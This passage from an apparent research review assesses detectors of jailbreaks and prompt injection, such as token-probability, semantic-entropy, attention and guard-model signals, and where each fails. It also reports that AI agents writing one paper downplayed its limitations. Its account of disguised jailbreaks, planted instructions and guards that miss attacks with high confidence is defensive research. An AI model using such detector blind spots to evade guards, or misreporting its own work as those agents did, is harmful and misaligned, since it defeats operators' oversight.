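For each model, the 50 disguised prompts all use the same disguise and differ only in the harmful request inside it, so each result is about a single jailbreak. Rubenbauer and colleagues tried nine disguises on Llama 3 8B and kept the one that worked most often. It had little effect on Llama 2, so they used a different one there. On DeepSeek's model, the 25th percentile, the average and the 75th percentile for disguised prompts are all 0.81, so many of the answers probably began with the same ten tokens.

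The disguise itself could also be causing the uncertainty. It adds odd words throughout the prompt, along with requests to play a character and reply in a kind of code. A model might well be uncertain how to begin such a reply even if the underlying request were harmless. Because the harmless prompts had no disguise, the test can't separate the effect of the jailbreak's format from that of a conflict with safety training. Putting harmless questions into the same disguise would separate them, much as Hoffend suggested for measurements inside the model.

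Rubenbauer and colleagues favour the conflict explanation, and say that a model without safety training shouldn't show the effect. Vicuna's results fit this prediction, since it answered 86% of the plainly harmful requests and scored slightly lower on disguised prompts (0.16) than on harmless ones (0.19). Mistral's results fit less well and look more like a reaction to the format. It answered 62% of the plainly harmful requests, which suggests fairly weak resistance, yet the disguise raised its average score from 0.14 to 0.59.

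SENTRY detected disguised prompts to Vicuna less well than the recall of 0.33 suggests. The 75th percentile of their scores was 0.24, below the threshold of 0.26, so SENTRY flagged less than a quarter of them. It flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts. The reported recall probably also counts plainly harmful requests that Vicuna answered, which would explain why it is higher. Counting such requests would also explain why DeepSeek's recall was only 0.68, when nearly all of its disguised prompts must have scored far above the threshold of 0.16.

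The check for success is also weak because it looks for refusal phrases, while the disguise used on most models includes an instruction to avoid some of those words. A refusal worded differently, or one that comes after the tenth token, would count as a successful attack. The error seems small on Llama 3 8B, where the keyword search counted all 50 attacks as successful and a manual check found that 47 were. It may be larger for Mistral and Vicuna, which have no standard refusal phrase. DeepSeek's model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it may not have started its answer within the first ten tokens.

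### The study that found semantic entropy failing

*The Consistency Confound* (2025) tested a different signal and reported that it failed almost completely. AI agents did most of the work on the paper, as Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. It was submitted to Agents4Science, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, and by the conference's scale AI did at least 95% of the experimental design, analysis and writing. The conference accepted the paper after reviews by three language models and one human, and the code passed an audit.

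The agents used semantic entropy as the signal but changed how answers were grouped. They converted each answer into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and grouped answers whose embeddings were close together, instead of using the usual check for whether answers implied each other. This method needs only the answers, so it would work on any commercial model, but it requires generating every answer several times.

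The semantic entropy detector missed 85% to 98% of harmful prompts from two benchmarks, JailbreakBench and HarmBench, when tested on models from the Llama and Qwen families. Simpler measures of how much the answers varied did better, and the detector's results changed sharply with its settings. Between 73% and 97% of the misses happened because the model refused every time in nearly the same words, which put the semantic entropy at or near 0.

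The exact figures warrant some caution. The agents initially expected semantic entropy to work and rewrote their hypotheses after the first experiment failed, so the explanation came after the result. A person had to step in when the agents overlooked degenerate outputs, and the agents played down the limitations in their first draft. One of the AI reviewers raised concerns about the detector's calibration and pointed out that the grouping method differs from standard semantic entropy. Trehan and Chopra's account also gives no false positive rate alongside the misses.

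The mechanism is plausible because developers train models to refuse harmful requests reliably, and a model that does so gives consistent answers. The human reviewer considered it a clear and reproducible failure.

### What happens to refused attacks

One study found that uncertainty detects 94% to 100% of attacks on four Llama models, while the other found that it misses nearly all attacks. Most of the difference comes from how the studies define an attack.

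Rubenbauer and colleagues count an attack as a positive for SENTRY only if the model answered it, because the model's existing defences have already dealt with the attacks it refused. *The Consistency Confound* attributes most of its misses to refusals, so it must have counted refused harmful prompts among those the detector should have caught. Many of those prompts probably weren't jailbreaks either. The original plan was to distinguish JailbreakBench's harmful prompts from its harmless ones, and the harmful ones are plain requests unless someone adds a jailbreak to them. They resemble SENTRY's plainly harmful group more than its disguised one.

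SENTRY's results look similar when scored by the same rule. On Llama 3 8B, it raised 19 false alarms. Given where the threshold sits, about 13 of them must have been on harmless prompts, which leaves about 6 on plainly harmful ones. If SENTRY had been expected to flag all 50 plainly harmful prompts, it would have missed about 44, or 88%. The same calculation for Llama 2 gives about 98%. Both miss rates fall within the range that *The Consistency Confound* reports for semantic entropy.

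This is because refusals had lower scores than answers to harmless prompts. Llama 2 averaged 0.01 when it refused a plainly harmful request, which means a typical token probability of 99%, and 0.14, or 87%, on harmless prompts. Falcon3 7B refused every harmful request, disguised or not, and scored 0.02 on the plain ones, 0.09 on the disguised ones and 0.21 on harmless prompts. On that model, a high score would be a sign that the prompt was harmless.

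Llama 3.1 8B's refusals were more uncertain than those of some other models. It refused 94% of plainly harmful prompts but scored 0.23 on them, compared with 0.16 on harmless ones. Under the stricter rule, SENTRY would miss a little under 60% of these harmful prompts. The uncertainty in refusals also accounts for much of SENTRY's lower precision on Llama 3.1, since a flagged refusal counts as a false alarm. Such an alarm does the user little harm because there was no useful answer to block.

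Excluding refusals from the results in *The Consistency Confound* would show how well semantic entropy detects attacks that work, but the published ranges are too wide to calculate that rate precisely. If semantic entropy missed 85 of 100 harmful prompts and 97% of those misses were refusals, it would have flagged 15 prompts and only two or three misses would remain. If it missed 98 and 73% of those were refusals, it would have flagged 2 and about 26 misses would remain. The detection rate on prompts that the model didn't consistently refuse could therefore be anywhere from about 7% to about 85%.

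The two signals would also differ on some successful attacks. If the careless-critic prompt worked every time but the chatbot's answers could open with "Oh", "Well" or "Darling", all the sampled answers would reveal the ending, so semantic entropy would be 0. The probabilities of the first few tokens would still be spread out, and SENTRY's score might be high, depending on how much weight those tokens get. A high SENTRY score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model was uncertain whether to comply.

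An operator who only wants to stop harmful answers can ignore refusals, and a keyword search finds many of them with little computation. Uncertainty would be little help to an operator who also wants to identify people attempting jailbreaks if the model's refusals show as little uncertainty as Llama 2's.

### Confidence in the first token

*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses even less of the answer than SENTRY does, only the probability of the most likely first token. The researchers expected jailbreaks to lower this probability because jailbreak prompts conflict with safety training and are unlike the prompts that training covered.

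This worked reasonably well on Llama 2 7B against AutoDAN, a program that evolves readable jailbreaks, with an AUROC of 0.89. It did much worse than chance on Vicuna, with an AUROC of 0.17 on the 7B version and 0.05 on the 13B version. An AUROC of 0.05 means that the 13B model was more confident about the jailbreak than about the harmless prompt in 95% of comparisons.

The way such attacks are made helps explain this. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* that automated attacks commonly search for a prompt that makes a chosen harmful output as probable as possible. If that output starts by agreeing to the request, a fully successful search leaves the model almost certain of its first word. The conflict may then show up only when the attack partly succeeds, getting an answer without removing all uncertainty.

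Chen and colleagues put a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before each prompt, which raised the model's confidence on harmless prompts more than on jailbreaks. A possible reason, based on their analysis of which words influence the answer, is that the instruction contributed more to the first token for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks on Vicuna 7B. With this and a second change, the AUROC against AutoDAN rose to 0.96 on Llama 2 7B, 0.80 on Vicuna 7B and 0.94 on Vicuna 13B.

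The other change was to the temperature, a number by which the software divides the model's raw scores before turning them into probabilities. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, but not equally for every prompt. In Chen and colleagues' example, one prompt has a single strong runner-up for the first token and another has two weaker ones:

| | Top token at temperature 1 | Top token at temperature 2 |
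|---|---|---|
| One strong runner-up | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Two weaker runners-up | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The model's answer to the second prompt goes from being the more confident of the two to the less confident. Changing the temperature can therefore reveal uncertainty that the top probability alone doesn't show. But Chen and colleagues chose the temperature for their experiments using training data, so the method needs some examples of attacks. The instruction mattered more than the temperature and accounted for nearly all of the improvement on Vicuna 7B.

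The method requires no extra run of the model. Chen and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5 using the probabilities from OpenAI's interface. But its false positive rates are high. In tests against AutoDAN on six models, it detected 68% to 96% of attacks, with false positive rates of 10% to 44%. The harmless prompts came from conversations, reasoning problems and a language-understanding benchmark, and were not chosen to resemble attacks.

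### A classifier on the first few tokens

Candogan and colleagues' detector takes the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions of the answer, which gives 250 numbers. A classifier trained on labelled examples uses these numbers to decide whether the prompt looks like an attack. The researchers had noticed that a harmless prompt usually leaves one or two likely candidates for the first token, while an attack leaves more, so the first token's entropy is higher. However, the classifier can use any pattern in the 250 numbers, including one in which attacks make the model more certain, so its success is only partly evidence that attacks make models unsure.

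The test included only attacks that had succeeded, as judged by Llama Guard, so refusals couldn't drag the detection rate down. The attacks came from up to four methods, and the harmless prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, and QNLI, a set of questions paired with passages. Put next to some of Chen and colleagues' results, and with one attack per 1,000 prompts, the reported rates give these precisions:

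| Method | Target model | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | 95.8% | 9.7% | 1.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | Guanaco 13B | 86.8% | 44.1% | 0.2% |
| Candogan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 99.8% | 0.04% | about 70% |
| Candogan and colleagues | Vicuna 13B | 93.7% | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Candogan and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 91.2% | 13.3% | 0.7% |

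The result on Llama 2 is far better than any of the others. It rests on one false alarm in 2,400 harmless prompts, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.2%, which would make the precision about a third. That would still be useful. However, 2,000 of the 2,400 prompts came from QNLI, and the classifier had trained on other QNLI prompts, so most of the harmless test prompts resembled its training data.

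On Vicuna, the same method raised false alarms nearly 300 times as often on the same kinds of harmless prompt. SENTRY also failed on Vicuna, and the plain first-token score reversed direction, whereas all three methods did well on Llama 2, which Meta trained heavily to refuse. This pattern supports the idea that the signal is a by-product of safety training. It also means that results on one model are a poor guide to results on another, and all these models are several generations old.

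The full method needs the model's scores for the whole vocabulary, which OpenAI's interfaces don't provide. For OpenAI's models, Candogan and colleagues instead used the five most likely tokens at each of 25 positions. The same restriction reduced the detection rate on Vicuna from 93.7% to 78.9%. On Llama 2, it made little difference to detection but raised the false positive rate to 0.54%. The GPT-4 test included only 40 attacks. The detector caught 9 of the 15 with garbled suffixes and all 25 from AutoDAN.

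### Predicting the entropy without sampling

Semantic entropy is slow to compute because the model has to write several answers to each prompt. In *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes*, Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) sample several answers only during training. They group the answers to each training prompt by meaning and compute an entropy score that also takes safety into account. Then they train a probe to predict that score from the model's hidden states before the model starts its answer. In use, the probe needs a single pass through the model and about a hundredth of the computation of methods that sample several answers.

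On Llama 3.2 3B, with 9,697 harmful and 7,000 harmless prompts, the AUROC was 0.989 and the accuracy was 96.7%. Accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms, so it doesn't determine the false positive rate. If the test prompts had the same mix as the whole collection, that rate could be anywhere from 0%, if every error was a missed attack, to about 7.9%, if every error was a false alarm. If harmful and harmless prompts had equal error rates, the false positive rate would be 3.3%. In that case, with one attack per 1,000 prompts, the precision (the share of flagged prompts that are attacks) would be about 3%.

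These probes do much better than *The Consistency Confound* would suggest, possibly because of the safety weighting. Ordinary semantic entropy gives consistent refusals and consistent harmless answers the same score, but a score that also considers safety can separate them. The probe may therefore be detecting harmful content as much as uncertainty. Comparing it with a probe trained directly on harmful and harmless labels would show what the entropy adds. The method needs the model's hidden states, so only the model's developers and users of open-weight models can apply it.

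### Inconsistency without probabilities

A detector can also change the prompt slightly and see whether the answer changes. SmoothLLM, which Candogan and colleagues tested for comparison, makes ten copies of a prompt with random character changes, gets an answer to each and classifies the prompt by whether most of the answers are refusals. Garbled suffixes tend to stop working when a few characters change, so a jailbreak that originally got an answer may get mostly refusals once it is altered. This method doesn't require access to the model's probabilities or hidden states.

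Its performance depended heavily on the target model. These are the figures for the version that swaps characters:

| Target model | Garbled suffixes detected | AlpacaEval flagged | QNLI flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.8% | 57.8% | 90.7% |
| Vicuna 13B | 99.7% | 12.5% | 46.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

Llama 2 seems to refuse damaged text of any kind, so nearly every prompt looks like an attack. GPT-4o mini seldom refuses the altered prompts, so nearly every prompt looks harmless. Both results depend more on how readily the model refuses in general than on any sign of conflict. Generating the ten answers also takes about 20 seconds per prompt on Llama 2, compared with 0.23 seconds for Candogan and colleagues' own detector.

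*NegBLEURT Forest* (Sleem, Francois and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's answers with expected safe responses and looks for anomalous ones. The method needs neither a calibrated threshold nor retraining of the model. A consistent refusal should pass because it matches the expected behaviour. Five identical harmful answers, which semantic entropy would miss, should still be detected because they are all equally far from a refusal.

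Their similarity score accounts for negation, which matters more for jailbreaks than for most other uses. "I can tell you how the film ends" and "I can't tell you how the film ends" share nearly all their words, so an embedding may place them close together. A detector that grouped answers by embedding could put compliance and refusal together and calculate an entropy of 0, even if the model was evenly split between them. SENTRY's weights have a related weakness because SENTRY measures a sentence's meaning by averaging its word vectors. Deleting "not" may hardly change that average, so the word that distinguishes refusal from compliance could get almost no weight.

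## Experiments on prompt injection: signals inside the model and the confidence of guard models

The experiments described so far test uncertainty signals almost entirely on jailbreaks. There is very little direct evidence that a model's own entropy or token probabilities reveal a prompt injection. In the clearest measurement, the model became more certain when it followed the injection, contrary to the usual hypothesis that attacks make a model less certain.

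### Entropy while a model follows an injection

In *DualSentinel*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured next-token entropy at each step of a model's answer. They studied attacks that force the model to write a fixed text chosen by the attacker. Some were prompt injections, and others used a backdoor, a hidden behaviour built into a model during training and set off by a particular trigger.

In normal answers, the entropy jumped up and down and came close to zero only briefly. While a model was writing the attacker's text, the entropy mostly stayed below 0.01 and barely changed from one token to the next. Pang and colleagues call this pattern an entropy lull. With five candidate tokens, an entropy of 0.01 means that the model gives one of them a probability of about 99.9%. When an injection made the model add the attacker's text after its normal answer, the entropy dropped where the added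 text began.

SENTRY, by contrast, flags answers with unusually high uncertainty. The two results are compatible, since a model may be uncertain at the start of an answer about whether to comply, then certain of each word once it is copying a given text. If so, the drop in uncertainty comes from the copying rather than the attack. A model should then also show the drop when it quotes a contract or repeats an address, and may not show it when it carries out an injection in its own words.

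Harmless answers can be highly certain, so Pang and colleagues add a second check. When the detector finds a lull, it runs the prompt again with an extra instruction that changes the task. A harmless answer should change with the task, while a hijacked one should still contain the lull. They report nearly 100% detection with almost no false positives. However, they mainly consider attacks by dishonest model developers and people who intercept a prompt on its way to the model, not by strangers who hide instructions in web pages.

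Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested a running total of entropy, but their test doesn't fill this gap because they looked for suffixes in the user's own message and compared them with the system prompt. A harmless web page or log file could easily differ from a system prompt in entropy.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses token probabilities, in a study of software agents. The researchers insert a two-option question at the start of the model's reasoning, such as whether a tool's output contains a directive about how to respond, and read the probabilities of the letters A and B. With the best question for each model, these probabilities distinguished injected from clean tool results with an AUROC of 0.837 to 0.947 on seven models and 0.753 on the smallest. These figures are somewhat optimistic because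 the best question was chosen from 96 using the same data.

A high probability for "yes" here means that the model rates an injection as very likely. It doesn't measure the model's uncertainty about what to do next. The other signals in this section come from inside the target model or from a guard model's verdict, and they don't measure uncertainty in the strict sense either.

### Attention Tracker and PIShield

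When a model processes a token, it draws on earlier tokens through attention. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head spreads weights that add up to 1 over the tokens so far. A detector called Attention Tracker uses these weights to check whether the model is still attending to the user's task. At the last token of the prompt, it computes for each of a few selected heads

focus = T / (T + U)

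where T is the total weight on the trusted task and U the total weight on the external text. The attack score is 1 minus the average focus. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email, and a head puts a weight of 0.3 on the request and 0.1 on the email. The focus is 0.75 and the score 0.25. If an injection in the email swaps the two weights, the score rises to 0.75.

*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind GCG) checks external text for instructions without using the task. A linear classifier takes the list of numbers that represents the text's last token at one layer of a model and classifies the text as containing an injected instruction or not. It was trained on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an instruction inserted. In the paper's tests, it flagged 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of attacks, on average. Those rates are good, but with one attack per 1,000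 texts they would give a precision of only about 16%.

The clean texts came from benchmarks of questions and passages, which contain few instructions. Real email contains many, such as a colleague's request to send a report by Friday. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield may flag such harmless instructions, and that the line between them and malicious ones is often unclear.

In the same study, Attention Tracker raised no false alarms on four sets of short texts, but it flagged 98% and 99% of harmless inputs on two sets of long documents. Length is a likely cause. If a head spread its attention evenly over all tokens, a 20-token request would have a focus of 0.2 next to an 80-token email and 0.002 next to a 10,000-token report. An operator would therefore need to vary the threshold with length or correct the focus for length.

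### Successful and failed attacks scored separately

In a comparison from October 2026, Gupta and Tembey tested these two detectors and three other signals on the same prompts. The exposure probe, from Dong and colleagues, is a linear classifier trained to recognise when the latest tool result contains an injection. The role probe builds on work by Ye and colleagues and measures how much the model's internal representation of external text resembles that of a system message. J-lens, a method from Anthropic, translates the model's internal states into words, and the detector checks these for terms such as "fraud" and "injection".

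The experiment covered 2,000 attacks on each of two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. Every prompt, including the 1,000 harmless controls, had a trusted task followed by external content, so a detector couldn't tell attacks from controls by their format. Another language model judged twice whether each response had followed the injected instruction, and doubtful cases went to a further round of judging. None of the detectors was trained on these outcomes.

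Each AUROC below compares one group of attacks with the same 1,000 controls:

| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

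On Qwen, Attention Tracker was excellent at separating successful attacks from harmless prompts and mediocre on failed ones, while PIShield was the reverse. Yet their overall AUROCs were 0.794 and 0.793. The overall figure is an average weighted by s, the share of attacks that succeed:

overall AUROC = s × (AUROC on successful attacks) + (1 − s) × (AUROC on failed attacks)

On Qwen, 800 of the 2,000 attacks succeeded, so s is 0.4, and the two detectors happen to come out level. With the same detectors and a different mix of attacks, either one could look much better:

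| Share of attacks that succeed | Attention Tracker | PIShield |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 40% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.66 |

The top row is closest to current commercial models, on which few attacks succeed. In a test on such a model, PIShield would score much higher than Attention Tracker, even though Attention Tracker is better at finding the attacks that do harm.

Gupta and Tembey didn't set thresholds, so the comparison has no false positive rates. Under the normal distributions used earlier to illustrate AUROC, a detector with an AUROC of 0.949 would catch about half of the successful attacks while flagging 1% of harmless prompts. PIShield, at 0.637, would catch about 3%.

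Their explanation is that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and therefore to reject. A subtle one leaves weaker signs of an attack but may influence the answer more. To follow a planted instruction, the model has to draw on the text that contains it, and Attention Tracker measures this. They also cite Ye and colleagues, who found that 2% of attacks succeeded in the tests where injected text looked least like a user's message inside the model, compared with 70% where it looked most like one.

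The exposure probe doesn't fit this explanation well. Like PIShield, it was trained on labels that show only whether an injection is present, and it uses the model's state at the end of the prompt. Yet the exposure probe did better on successful attacks and PIShield did better on failed ones. The two classifiers were trained on different examples and use different layers, and either difference could affect the results as much as the property the researchers meant to detect. Successful and failed attacks may also have differed in wording, length or type.

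To get enough successful attacks, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed ones with strengthened versions that worked, all made by the same method. These account for 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma, so a detector that happened to respond to that method would score much higher there. On Qwen they account for only 53 of 800, and the same three signals did better on successful attacks, so the method can't be the main reason for the pattern.

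### Refusing only the injections that would work

A detector that blocks every input containing an injection can stop a user from getting an email summarised, even when the model would have ignored the injection and summarised the email correctly. *BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains two classifiers on attention weights much like those in Attention Tracker. One predicts whether an injection is present, and the other predicts whether the model will follow it. BASIS refuses an input only if both predictions are positive.

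They measure needless refusals separately from ordinary false positives, as the share of resisted injections that the defence blocks. Suppose 100 emails contain injections and the model would follow 10 of them. A perfect presence detector blocks all 100, which stops every attack but also blocks 90 emails that the model would have handled safely. If a second classifier catches 9 of the 10 dangerous emails and wrongly blocks 9 of the other 90, it lets through one attack and 81 emails that the model handles safely. Blocking every injection also lets anyone stop an assistant from reading a document by planting a clumsy injection in it.

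Gupta and Tembey report that the presence classifier in BASIS had an AUROC of 1.000, but the same score predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. The classifier trained on success averaged 0.953. Success seems harder to predict in agents. On Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues' probes for the presence of an injection had AUROCs of 0.959 to 0.976, and their probes trained on success had AUROCs of 0.825 to 0.891.

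Labeling whether an attack succeeded also takes more work, because someone has to run each attack and judge the response. The labels apply only to the model that produced the responses, so a developer who updates the model would probably have to collect them again.

### Recognising an injection without resisting it

Whether an injection will succeed is hard to predict partly because a model can register the injection and still do nothing to guard against it. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and their exposure probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of these turns, Gupta and Tembey report, the model explicitly recognised the risk in its written reasoning but did not guard against it in its next action. In another 30.9%, the reasoning never mentioned the risk. That leaves at most about 22% in which recognition led to a defensive action.

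The 47.0% is not an attack success rate, because an agent can fail to defend itself in one turn without later doing what the attacker wants. It also comes from one fairly small model. But it shows that neither the internal signal nor an explicit statement of the risk is enough to predict safe behaviour.

Models seem to develop this recognition before safety training. Dong and colleagues found strong signals in the base versions of two Qwen models, with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. However, Zou and colleagues found no layer of the base Llama-3.1-8B where PIShield worked well, and concluded that training to follow instructions is critical. The two studies used different models, attacks and formats, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

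Dong and colleagues then used the probe to trigger a defence. When the probe flagged a turn, they started the model's reasoning with a short reminder not to follow injected instructions, and they did the same for the next three turns. On a set of difficult tests, 47.2% of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded without this defence and 2.9% with it. On Qwen3.5-27B, the defence reduced the rate from 34.6% to zero. Qwen3.5-27B completed 92.4% of ordinary tasks without the defence and 89.7% with it. With the reminder on every turn, it completed only 82.4%.

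A false alarm does much less harm when the detector triggers a little extra reasoning than when it blocks the input. The agent usually still finishes the task, so an operator can tolerate a higher false positive rate.

### Harmful intent and success in jailbreaks

A similar study of jailbreaks found an even sharper split. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell harmful prompts from safe ones by the target model's attention weights. They then presented each of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests both plainly and inside a jailbreak. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered all of them.

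The jailbreaks raised the share of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer from 5% to 27%. They also made harmful requests harder for the classifier to distinguish from harmless ones, lowering its AUROC from 0.936 to 0.803.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the score could distinguish the 27 successful jailbreaks from the 73 failed ones. The AUROC was 0.220, so a successful attack scored higher than a failed one only 22% of the time. This figure comes from comparing successful attacks with failed ones, so it isn't directly comparable with Gupta and Tembey's figures, which come from comparing attacks with harmless prompts.

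They then used the score as a filter, with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts. The filter stopped 31 of the 73 failed jailbreaks (42.5%) but only 4 of the 27 successful ones (14.8%). That was still better than blocking 5% of prompts at random, which would have stopped one or two of the 27. But a reader told only that the filter blocked 35 of 100 jailbreaks would not know that most of those attacks would have failed anyway.

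The reversal may occur because a disguise that hides the harmful intent from the classifier also hides it from whatever makes the model refuse. Luo and colleagues treat a similar explanation as a hypothesis. A classifier trained on outcomes reached an AUROC of 0.930 using the same internal features, so the model does contain the information needed to predict whether an attack will succeed.

The evidence rests on only 27 successful jailbreaks, and language models judged which attempts succeeded. A second judge accepted only 14 of the 27, although the AUROC stayed at 0.220. The reversal was even stronger on a Qwen model, with just 10 successes, but on a Mistral model the score was close to chance. Mistral answered most of the harmful requests even without a jailbreak, which left few refusals for the jailbreaks to overcome.

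The study also tested an uncertainty signal, perplexity. On 350 other jailbreak prompts, 133 of them successful, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.487 for predicting success, which is no better than guessing.

### How guard models score the attacks they miss

A guard model's score often looks like a probability, and an application may treat a low score as assurance that the input is safe. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested how reliable that assurance is for three released guards: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2. Biswas set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a collection of direct injections, then used the same threshold for every other kind of input.

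These are the shares of attacks each guard missed:

| Attack | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2 86M | Prompt-Guard-2 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Scams or misinformation planted in documents | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Instructions planted in documents to change the output | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

The third row covers instructions such as translating the answer, encoding it or replacing it with emoji. These contain nothing harmful, and the guards appear to respond more to harmful wording than to the presence of a planted instruction. When Biswas put harmlessly worded instructions into documents, the guards gave them average scores of 0.07 or less.

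The false positive rate didn't stay at 1% either. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 39.7% of the harmless documents but only 30.7% of the documents attacked with an instruction to change the output. *Beyond AUROC* found a similar rise in false positives for detectors that read a model's internal state. One of them, with thresholds set to flag 5% of curated harmless prompts, flagged about 12% to 27% of prompts from real users.

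The documents in Biswas's test all came from one benchmark. Half of them had no more than 19 tokens, including the injection, so the miss rates may not apply to long web pages.

Biswas also measured the guards' confidence in their verdicts on the attacks they missed. A score of 0.003 for a missed attack means a nominal confidence of 99.7% that the input is harmless. Average confidence on missed attacks was between 99% and 100% wherever there were enough misses to measure it, whether the guard missed few attacks or nearly all of them.

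The low thresholds account for part of this result, as Biswas points out. Prompt-Guard-2 86M had a threshold of 0.004, so any attack it missed scored below 0.004, which counts as at least 99.6% confidence that the prompt is harmless. Its misses scored about 0.001 to 0.002 on average, which is clearly below the threshold but not far enough below to show that the guard could not distinguish these attacks from ordinary text. Even a score of 0.003 could be higher than the scores of most harmless prompts.

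Biswas ran the document injections on two small Qwen models, and a little over 40% succeeded. The attacks that ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught, so these guards were no better at catching attacks that worked than attacks that failed. Rewording the injections as innocuous prose made the guards miss more of them, though many of the reworded attacks no longer worked.

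### Why a calibration error of 0.062 can hide missed attacks

A score is well calibrated if it matches the actual frequency of attacks, so that about 20% of the inputs scored 0.2 are attacks. The usual way to check this is to sort inputs into bins by score and compute

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − share of attacks in bin b|

where n_b is the number of inputs in bin b and N is the total. For Prompt-Guard-2 86M on documents with planted scams and misinformation, this pooled error was 0.062, which looks good. Computed on the attacks alone, the error was 0.907.

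Both figures follow from the same scores. The test had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. Every attack should ideally score 1, so an error of 0.907 means that the attacks scored only about 0.09 on average. But attacks make up just 60 of the 838 inputs, so in the pooled figure their error shrinks to about

0.907 × 60 / 838 = 0.065

The harmless documents scored close to 0, so they added almost no error. A guard that gave every input a score of 0 would never detect an attack, but its pooled error on this test would be 0.072, hardly worse than 0.062. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, its pooled error would be 0.001.

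The 0.907 is 1 minus the average score the guard gave to attacks, so it doesn't measure calibration in the ordinary sense. A guard that scored every input at 0.072, the share of attacks in the test, would be perfectly calibrated, yet its error on the attacks alone would be 0.928. The 0.907 shows that the guard gave most attacks low scores, which can't be seen in the pooled figure, but it doesn't show whether those scores misstated the guard's uncertainty.

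### Sending uncertain cases to a second check

Biswas argues that having a person or a better model check the inputs the guard is unsure about won't catch the missed attacks, because the guard doesn't appear unsure about them. At a score of 0.003, the entropy over the guard's two verdicts is only about 0.02. A rule that forwards inputs scored between 0.1 and 0.9 would let all of the missed attacks through, since they all scored below 0.03.

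The operator could instead forward the highest-scoring few percent of inputs, however low their scores are. Whether this works depends only on how well the guard ranks attacks above harmless inputs. It might help Prompt-Guard-2 86M detect planted scams and misinformation, where its AUROC was 0.894, but it couldn't help ProtectAI-v2 detect instructions to change the output, where its AUROC was 0.424. Even after Biswas reset ProtectAI-v2's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless documents, the guard missed 99.3% of those attacks.

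Biswas found a failure that is easier to fix in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model used as a guard. The model was asked whether the input contained an injection, and its score came from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". With the threshold set on direct injections, it missed 80.5% of the instructions to change the output, but its AUROC was 0.909 and it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. A lower threshold would therefore catch more attacks before false alarms reached 1%. To choose that threshold, the operator would need harmless documents like those the application receives.

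## Tests on attacks and data a detector was not built on

A detector can do well in a test because the test resembles its training data. For example, most of the harmless prompts in Candogan and colleagues' test came from a collection that had also supplied training prompts. An operator can't rely on that resemblance, because traffic comes from new sources and attackers change their methods. Perplexity filters that caught garbled suffixes missed fluent jailbreaks, and guard models were over 99% confident on average when they missed planted instructions.

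The tests below mostly concern trained classifiers, not uncertainty signals. But the problem affects any detector whose threshold, direction or weights are based on examples.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) assembled 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them attacks. Merging two similar datasets left 17, of which six contain only attacks, five contain only harmless prompts and six contain both.

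One of the attack datasets, Mosscap, consists of attempts to get a chatbot to reveal a password. Every prompt in it includes the same instructions telling the chatbot to protect the password. A detector trained on some of these prompts can catch the rest just by recognising those instructions. If it also trains on the Enron dataset, which contains only harmless business emails, it can learn to treat business emails as safe. Both shortcuts work as long as the test uses the same datasets, but the second would make the detector miss an injection hidden in a business email.

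Shortcuts like these could account for a very good score. Based on the published mix of labels, always guessing the more common label in each prompt's dataset would be right about 90% of the time. The dataset is also easy to recognise from the model's internal features. Fomin trained a classifier to do this, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

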